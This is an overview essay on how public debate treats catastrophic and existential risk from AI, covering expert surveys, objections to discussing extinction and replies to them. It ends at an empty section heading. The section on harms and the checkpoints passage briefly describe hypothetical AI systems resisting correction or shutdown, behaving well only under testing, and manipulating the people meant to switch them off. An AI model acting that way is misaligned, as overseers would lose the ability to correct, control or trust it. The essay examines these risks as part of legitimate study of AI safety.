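# How public discussion treats catastrophic and existential risks from AI

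## What the dispute is about and how it can be studied

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently end their control over their own future. Some AI researchers, company executives and government officials take that possibility seriously enough to raise it in public. Others in the same professions consider such claims too speculative for mainstream discussion, or a distraction from the harm AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the debate's prominence to the release of the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Six months later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

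### The harms in question

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, for example because an AI system pursuing a goal of its own releases several engineered diseases at once. Existential risk includes extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. For example, people might survive, but AI systems could run armies, governments and economies with nobody ever able to take back control. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm that humanity could recover from, such as terrorists using an AI system to help start a pandemic that kills ten million people. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud (in which criminals imitate a real person's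 face or voice) among the harms people suffer daily.

Experts who expect advanced AI to be dangerous mostly worry about loss of control or misuse. Developers train an AI system to do well on some measure of success, which never captures exactly what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that an advanced system will therefore do what its makers asked for, which may differ from what they meant. Developers notice and correct this fault in a weak system. A much more capable system could have reason to prevent the correction, since it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, and it might behave well only while it is being tested. Misuse requires no such fault, because a system that works as designed can help a group build a weapon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a list of causes from Hendrycks,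 Mazeika and Woodside that adds two more: competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, and accidents or leaks at careless organisations. Both make loss of control and misuse more likely.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: how large the risk is, whether it is a proper subject for newspapers, legislatures, scientific journals and summits, and how people in those places discuss it. Answering one does not settle the others. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand may still want a parliament to debate it, given the stakes. A speaker who puts it at one in five may not mention it for fear that the audience will stop listening. Even a careful count of newspaper articles about the risk does not establish how many there should be.

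The second and third questions depend on norms of discussion, meaning shared expectations about what people can say in a given setting without ridicule or loss of standing. People can treat a subject as unsuitable without arguing that the claims about it are false, for example by laughing at it or dismissing it as fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They observed that the topic caused concern in some quarters, while in others the same issues were "ignored or considered science fiction."

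Attacks on motive are common too. Hoes and Gilardi describe a frequent complaint that talk of extinction serves the interests of technology companies, and researchers who survey opinion on the risk have had to answer the charge that they are pleasing their funders. Relabelling is less overt. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* calls the people who issue warnings AI "doomers", which presents their forecast as a matter of temperament. An organiser can also relabel the subject by replacing "extinction" in a draft with "safety" or "security". Omission from an agenda is the hardest to detect because it leaves no remark to quote, so an observer has to compare the agenda with an earlier one or with what participants had asked for.

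Any of these can be legitimate. Funding does sometimes bias research, and a conference on hiring software has no duty to cover human extinction. But none of them addresses how large the risk is.

### What experts say when asked for a number

The most cited figure in public debate comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted every researcher they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. Each respondent saw one of three similar questions, chosen at random. The most general asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey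 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts the headlines that followed, which all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines misstate the question, which covers existential risk as a whole, including outcomes where people survive under the permanent rule of machines.

The median and mean differ because a minority gave very high answers. If ten hypothetical respondents answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, the median, or midpoint of the ranked answers, would be 5 percent. The mean would be 16.3 percent, and almost three quarters of it would come from the two highest answers. The real answers followed a similar pattern, with the middle 90 percent ranging from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is better for giving every respondent's probability equal weight. Neither shows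 how far apart the respondents are.

The well-known median of 5 percent is also sensitive to the question's wording. On the general question, 47 percent of respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or more, and hardly anyone chose a number between 5 and 10. A second version asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI, and 51 percent answered 10 or more. That difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median to 10 percent. The median should not have risen, since disaster through loss of control cannot be likelier than disaster through AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the group's answers. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on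 whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

Critics have mostly asked who chose to reply to the survey, and Scientific American raised the possibility that respondents leaned toward alarm. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who began reached the final page. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, which is hard to explain if worried activists dominated the sample. This supports the median, but a modest number of committed people could affect the mean more, because it depends on the high answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, however, the people least familiar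 with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The two surveys measured familiarity differently, and both results may hold.

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. More than half of those asked rated the problem Russell describes as very important or among the most important in the field. AI Impacts uses the numbers to refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and otherwise treats them only as rough estimates. This caution seems right because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, experts in a technology have no special record of forecasting its effects.

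AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ. Other groups have since asked experts different questions. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as they are. But the threshold for a catastrophe was low. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses qualified, and the FBI recorded roughly a fifth of that sum in cybercrime losses in 2025.

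The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a far higher threshold, a disaster caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and in May and June 2026 it asked them for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid progress. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's forecast of such a disaster this century rises fivefold in the rapid case. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations of how capable AI will become, although the panel also differed on whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

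A 2022 forecasting tournament shows that the choice of expert also matters. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their results with the tournament's forecasts, which Karger and colleagues collected from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
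|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same, through inability to control AI | No date | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
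| Tournament participants, 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction only | 2100 | Medians: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 272 AI experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI disaster killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Medians: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

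Discussion does not always close gaps between estimates of AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

A survey at University College London instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3 percent prioritized existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, reports that the team questioned more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not much concerned about the existential threat. The 3 percent result is compatible with the 5 percent median, because a person can assign a real probability to disaster and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

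Outside surveys, people give personal estimates of the probability of doom, or p(doom). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46 percent for the researcher Paul Christiano and more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to warn of the danger. It also notes that people should not rank these figures against each other, because many don't specify a date and "doom" can mean extinction, lasting disempowerment or something less. Amodei's figure was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which need not be permanent.

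Chatbots now supply such figures too. When Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 percent, and the answers varied far less than the researchers' had. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

### Evidence about the discussion itself

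None of these numbers settles whether the risk belongs in mainstream discussion, or how people discuss it. The main evidence on the first question is argument. Analysis can show whether a reason for silence is sound, but not how many people act on it. People who stayed quiet can describe motives that no document records, though researchers must then trust their memory and honesty. Speeches, hearings and official statements show who said what and when. They are weak evidence of what speakers privately believed, and weaker evidence of what they decided to leave out.

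Polls can find wide worry about a subject that hardly anyone thinks of unprompted, so they need to be read beside evidence of salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. Counts of news stories and online searches help, but a count does not distinguish a respectful article from a mocking one. Poll results also depend on who is sampled. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a version of the 2023 survey question to people attending a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The attendees' median answer was already in the 40 to 60 percent band before the talk began, but people who choose to attend such a talk are a poor guide to the views of the general public.

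Experiments can separate cause from coincidence. In three studies, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people to read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none, so differences between the groups' later answers reflect the headlines. A few minutes of reading in an online study may still have a different effect from years of coverage. The nearest precedent for effects over decades is climate change, another large and uncertain danger that scientists have had to explain to the public. Researchers can use it as a guide to what to look for with AI, as far as the two problems are alike.

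## Arguments for keeping extinction out of mainstream discussion, and the replies

In June 2023, a month after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its main charges in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors contrasted talk of extinction with "actual risks", likened it to a magician's sleight of hand, suggested that it helps technology firms, and called it unconstructive fearmongering. Other critics have developed each charge into a separate argument. Only some of these arguments bear on whether the risk is real, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

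### Speculation without usable probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most detailed case that nobody can put a useful number on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A government should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, unless it can justify the decision to reasonable people who disagree.
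2. If the decision rests on a probability, someone has to derive that probability from similar past events, deduce it from a reliable theory, or point to the forecaster's record.
3. None of these methods works for extinction from AI.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on estimates of its probability.

The third premise needs the most defence. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers, but nobody has records of anything like extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. For example, astronomers can use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to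 work out how often a civilisation-ending one should occur. But the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

A good forecasting record on elections or wars is weak evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead if the two answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, about a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still more than any human forecaster is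 likely to manage. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

This argument is about how much anyone can know about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to officials using numerical forecasts of it to justify costly laws. They don't object to the forecasts as research or ask forecasters to stop publishing them, so their conclusion is much narrower than a case for not discussing the risk.

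Other critics treat the subject as fiction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In 2026 Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, called it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes debate. An idea's origin is poor evidence against it, since novelists wrote about spaceflight before engineers achieved it. The complaint has more force against people who borrow a plot from fiction and give no reason to think it will happen.

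In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected both utopian and dystopian pictures of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects the world, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against its dangers.

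None of this makes extinction easier to forecast, so the 2024 argument can still hold. But the same essay included the remark that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. That comparison looks weaker coming from people who expect highly capable AI systems to be widely available and want society to prepare for them.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Price's reply begins with a rule from safety engineering. The more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks that even well-qualified commentators forget this because it has no catchy name, and he proposes "big bang, low bar". (Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, had made an early version of the reply within weeks of the editorial.)

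The rule implies that the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Price takes this point from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency department admits many people who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack would be worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person would be worse, so the prosecution has to prove its case. Wrongly dismissing extinction risk could lead to everyone's death, while wrongly discussing it wastes time and money. Price concludes that people who want to set the subject aside carry by far the heavier burden, even if they are experts in AI. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it, and he calls their dismissiveness little short of reckless.

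The expected loss from a hazard is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose one hazard has a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The first has an expected loss of 5,000 deaths and the second 80,000, although the second will almost certainly never happen. The two expected losses would be equal only if the chance of the second hazard fell to 1 in 1.6 million.

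Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a benchmark. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100, 0.38 percent, is 38,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, because the airline figure is a rate per flight and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight. But even a limit a thousand times higher would be far below the median estimate of these fairly sceptical forecasters.

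However, expected loss measures what is at stake, not what attention would achieve. Halving the first hazard in the example would save 2,500 expected lives. Work on the second would have to remove about 3 percent of its small probability to save as many. If nobody knew how to do that, the money would do more good spent on the first. Price's rule is therefore a strong reason to examine a danger but a weaker reason to prioritize it over others.

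Price expects the objection that AI forecasts lack data, and he answers it with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a cold night caused its rubber seals to fail. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours against the launch, without large statistical trials to cite. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. The managers had to launch or wait, and either choice meant acting on somebody's rough judgement. Price acknowledges an important difference, which is that the engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas experts who warn about AI mostly fear machines that do not yet exist.

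Narayanan and Kapoor also think the burden of proof is unequal, but unlike Price, they place it on people who want governments to restrict AI. They argue that these people must justify their probabilities because restrictions take away freedom. Price is writing about whether to dismiss a subject, while Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about whether to regulate on the basis of a probability estimate. Discussing a danger in a newspaper or a parliament takes away no one's freedom, so a person could accept both arguments, supporting open discussion while opposing restrictions that rest only on forecasts.

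The conflict returns once a government has to act, since leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision. A reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how, if the estimates are so unreliable, they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The essay advises governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, and added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

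#### The mugging objection

Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely he is to pay, he can name a reward so large that, even multiplied by that tiny probability, it exceeds the money in the wallet. Price's rule seems open to the same trick, since anyone could block any project by inventing a big enough disaster. For example, someone could claim that a new telescope has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the lives of a hundred billion billion future people. The expected loss would be 100 million lives, so under the rule nobody could build the telescope.

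Price accepts that this is a reasonable point against careless use of the rule. He replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which gives them grounds to dismiss the mugger. He also argues that the objection is irrelevant to AI at present because the probabilities experts claim are very far from tiny.

The second part depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. But doubting the estimates does not bring the risk below the bar. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that existential risk from AI is zero, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the surveyed researchers' median estimate of 5 percent is right. That person should put the risk at 0.5 percent. To reach 1 in 10 million this way, they would have to be 99.9998 percent sure that the risk is zero, and few critics claim to be anywhere near that sure.

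Price's case also differs from the mugging because the mugger can raise his offer without limit, while Price counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. The case is more vulnerable to the comparison when people also count everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety, and they compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational.

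### Distraction from immediate harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern or resources away from immediate harms. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) and concluded that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. The scholars objected to wildly optimistic stories as well as frightening ones.

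Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made one of the best-known later statements of the argument in 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. These, they write, are the real threat of AI, and corporate laboratories misdirect regulators toward imaginary ones. Ethicists whose paper is the subject of the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* direct a similar complaint at technology leaders and at the reporters who invite their predictions. The reasoning comes to this:

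1. Attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise go to immediate harms.
3. Immediate harms deserve it more.
4. People should therefore stop talking about extinction, or do so much less.

This argument is about the effects of talking about extinction. Its first two premises could be true even if the risk were high, but the third arguably could not, because it would then be right to shift attention to the larger danger. Hanna and Bender can assert the third premise because they think the danger is imaginary. Someone who is unsure has to weigh the two kinds of harm first, and that depends on the disputed probabilities.

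Most replies dispute the second premise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that politicians had neglected present problems in favour of future ones, and found them working on both. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk that would have covered only the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. The British government's 2023 summit did concentrate on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues see nothing odd in that, since climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

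These examples refute the strong claim that discussing extinction crowds out everything else. They are weaker evidence against a partial effect, because nobody knows what the same politicians would have done if the subject had never come up. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Uuk and his co-authors concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, removing bias and abuse from training data may help the people AI harms now but do little about a system that escapes human control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individual opinion did not support the distraction hypothesis.

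A simpler reply is that people can discuss both extinction and AI's present harms, as Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in Time magazine. Price adds that the two subjects are connected, citing Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on how decisions about a technology now can limit people's later choices. For example, a regulator with no power to inspect today's hiring software will struggle to inspect something more dangerous. But people who share an interest in oversight must still choose between projects when a budget covers only one.

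### The interests of AI companies

Some critics say that extinction talk persists because it pays. Their argument has these steps:

1. AI companies gain when people think their products could end civilisation, because this attracts investors and makes the companies look like the only people able to control the danger.
2. Company leaders encourage people to think so.
3. People should disregard a claim that serves the interests of those who spread it.
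4. Journalists and lawmakers should therefore disregard warnings of extinction.

One version of the argument is that frightening stories about AI serve as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an alarming anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold. The anecdote comes from a document that OpenAI published about its GPT-4 model. The document leaves out the human prompts and interventions that make the model's behaviour less remarkable. The magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because no money could buy better advertising. Bender still takes a similar view. In a National Geographic article summarised in the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says that when companies say "AI" they are really asking venture capitalists for money.

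The other version concerns regulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse, pointing to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small.

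Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Neither a US government document from 2016 nor a European Commission document from 2021 listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The timing fits his theory, but it would also fit ordinary lobbying about costs and competitiveness. He thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they conspired.

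Swoboda and fellow philosophers doubt that it would make sense for AI companies to publicise the danger of their own products. Tobacco and energy companies usually played their risks down. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry did too, and takes this as a sign of how new the AI industry's approach is. Swoboda and colleagues think the approach would be strange, because a frightened public tends to demand more regulation. They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Such agreements are hard to reconcile with a plan to publicise danger, though a company might want the warnings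 to come only from its chief executive.

Companies also don't all have the same interest. As head of global affairs at Meta, one of the largest AI developers, the former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions. If a commercial motive discredits warnings of extinction, it also discredits his remarks.

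The argument is about motives, and its third premise makes it fail as a test of truth. A fire-alarm salesman profits from fear of fire, but the danger is still real. Motive matters when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Hanna and Bender point out that nobody outside OpenAI could check some of its claims about GPT-4, because the company would not disclose the training data. A reporter is right to distrust a warning that rests on private test results, but that is no reason to distrust published reasoning that anyone can examine, or people with nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. Price cautions that people whose work or budgets would suffer from a safety warning also have a motive to attack whoever gives it.

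A related objection is that the executives do not act as if they believed what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the one-sentence statement, argued that signatories who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to anyone who believed that in 2023, but it does not apply to someone who feared systems several generations away. Even proof that an executive was a hypocrite would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

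Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Americans as suspicious of nearly everything an AI company can tell them. If a company promises that today's products will transform their lives, they look at their own experience and see little reason for the excitement. If it says that tomorrow's products could be vastly more powerful, they ask why it is racing to build them. Because this suspicion applies to whatever a company says, it doesn't help people tell an honest warning from a dishonest one.

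### Fear that serves no purpose

*Nature*'s word "fearmongering" suggests a different argument, that responsible people should not publicly warn of extinction because the warnings frighten people who can do nothing useful with the fear. On this view, the fear also harms them, driving some to despair and perhaps a few to violence. The argument is about the effects of speaking, but it also depends on whether the risk is real, because frightening people about a real danger can save them.

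Evidence for the harm is thin. Some of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed saw threatening stories as a source of moral panic, but they were giving their impressions and had not measured anyone's fear. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on whether warnings had turned the public against AI. Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view, but blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He has an interest in that answer because he gave some of the warnings himself. A survey could test his explanation by checking whether people who have heard the warnings distrust AI more than similar people who have not.

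The most serious version of the charge is that warnings about extinction lead to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a firebomb. Police accused a man from Texas, and in June they were also looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set the date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). An accusation doesn't prove guilt or motive. Even if a court established that fear of extinction had motivated the attacker, one case could not show how often such warnings lead to violence, or whether softer wording would have prevented the attack.

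Replies to this argument mostly dispute that the fear is useless. People who issue warnings usually want action, such as the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its letter. Some sceptics of the warnings also insist that action is possible. Steven Pinker answers the idea of an all-powerful malevolent computer with "don't build one". Others, including Blake Richards and his co-authors, argue that an AI system could not take over without a fully automated economy or access to suitable weapons, so humans would have many chances to stop it.

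Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and find it strongest for decisions made before anyone builds a superintelligence. They are doubtful about later checkpoints, because a system far more capable than humans could earn money on financial markets and manipulate the people meant to switch it off. Whether or not later checkpoints would work, the argument is a reason not to despair. It is also a reason to discuss extinction openly, because voters and officials cannot use a checkpoint if nobody tells them what it is for.

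In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport makes a narrower proposal. He asks AI companies to stop what he calls "doom trolling", to explain the benefits and costs of their products as other firms do, and to affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. He argues that a company can build useful products from generative AI without moving toward any such danger. If he is right, the warnings are needless. But a promise about intentions would reassure only people who fear that companies mean harm, not people who worry about loss of control, because they fear a disaster that nobody intends.

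Price replies more generally that safety experts often have to tell people things they do not want to hear, and that this is no reason to doubt them. This reply defends the content of a warning but does not settle how to phrase it. A speaker who takes the risk of despair seriously could tell listeners what they can do, though experiments are needed to test whether such changes help.

### Whether the two kinds of risk are separate

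Some critics accept that AI could cause a disaster but see no need to discuss extinction separately. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one such view as the argument from human frailty, which holds that AI is dangerous only when combined with familiar human failings, such as recklessness, malice or what the roboticist Noel Sharkey called the stupidity of believing the hype. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those failings, and correcting them would also reduce the existential risk, so nobody needs to devote much attention to scenarios in which machines take over.

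The philosophers agree that fixing ordinary failings would reduce many serious risks, but they object that someone has to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also describe a disaster in which separate researchers each act sensibly and their discoveries become dangerous only when combined. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every possible disaster is blamed on human frailty, the argument is no longer a guide to what to fix. The philosophers add that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligence.

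In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between existential risk and other harms from AI, and observes that people on both sides rely on it. Hinton, for example, has said that his concerns are different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In the usual account of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an extremely capable AI system causes one sudden event. In the alternative, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, smaller harms build up and interact, institutions lose their ability to recover, and eventually a shock that they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

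A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the accumulative path. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Household devices have become easy targets for criminals. None of these problems threatens civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official instructions, so governments cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

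The main difference from a list of separate harms is that each step makes the next one worse. In a society with working institutions, a power cut is an emergency, but in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario it also causes failures in the systems people would need to repair it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that earlier societies were far less connected. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can now become global. This explains why a modern collapse might be fast and widespread, but not why it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe has to be. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that claims only catastrophic risk, and the scenario supports that version better. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows a possible route to disaster but gives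 no estimate of its likelihood.

If even the weaker version is right, the distraction argument is less persuasive. Work on disinformation or surveillance would reduce both present harm and the chance of a much larger disaster, so people focused on one would have less reason to compete with people focused on the other. Kasirzadeh says research on how social harms compound should receive as much attention as research on the failures of superintelligence. That position equally challenges people who discuss only rogue machines and critics who discuss only present harms.

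The account still leaves some trade-offs. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced systems. Accumulative risk calls for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. A government could build both kinds of oversight, as Kasirzadeh proposes, but it would still have to decide which to fund first.

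## Why some people who feared the risk kept quiet about it

Some people who thought the danger was real nevertheless avoided the subject in public, or described it more mildly than they did among friends. They have explained their reasons mostly in blog posts and on two websites popular with people who worry about AI, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

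This testimony probably overrepresents people who oppose silence, because those who still think it wise to keep quiet have little reason to publish an essay about it. Most of the accounts also date from after ChatGPT's release, when the subject had become easier to raise, so the writers may underestimate how risky it once seemed to speak up.

### Fear of seeming strange

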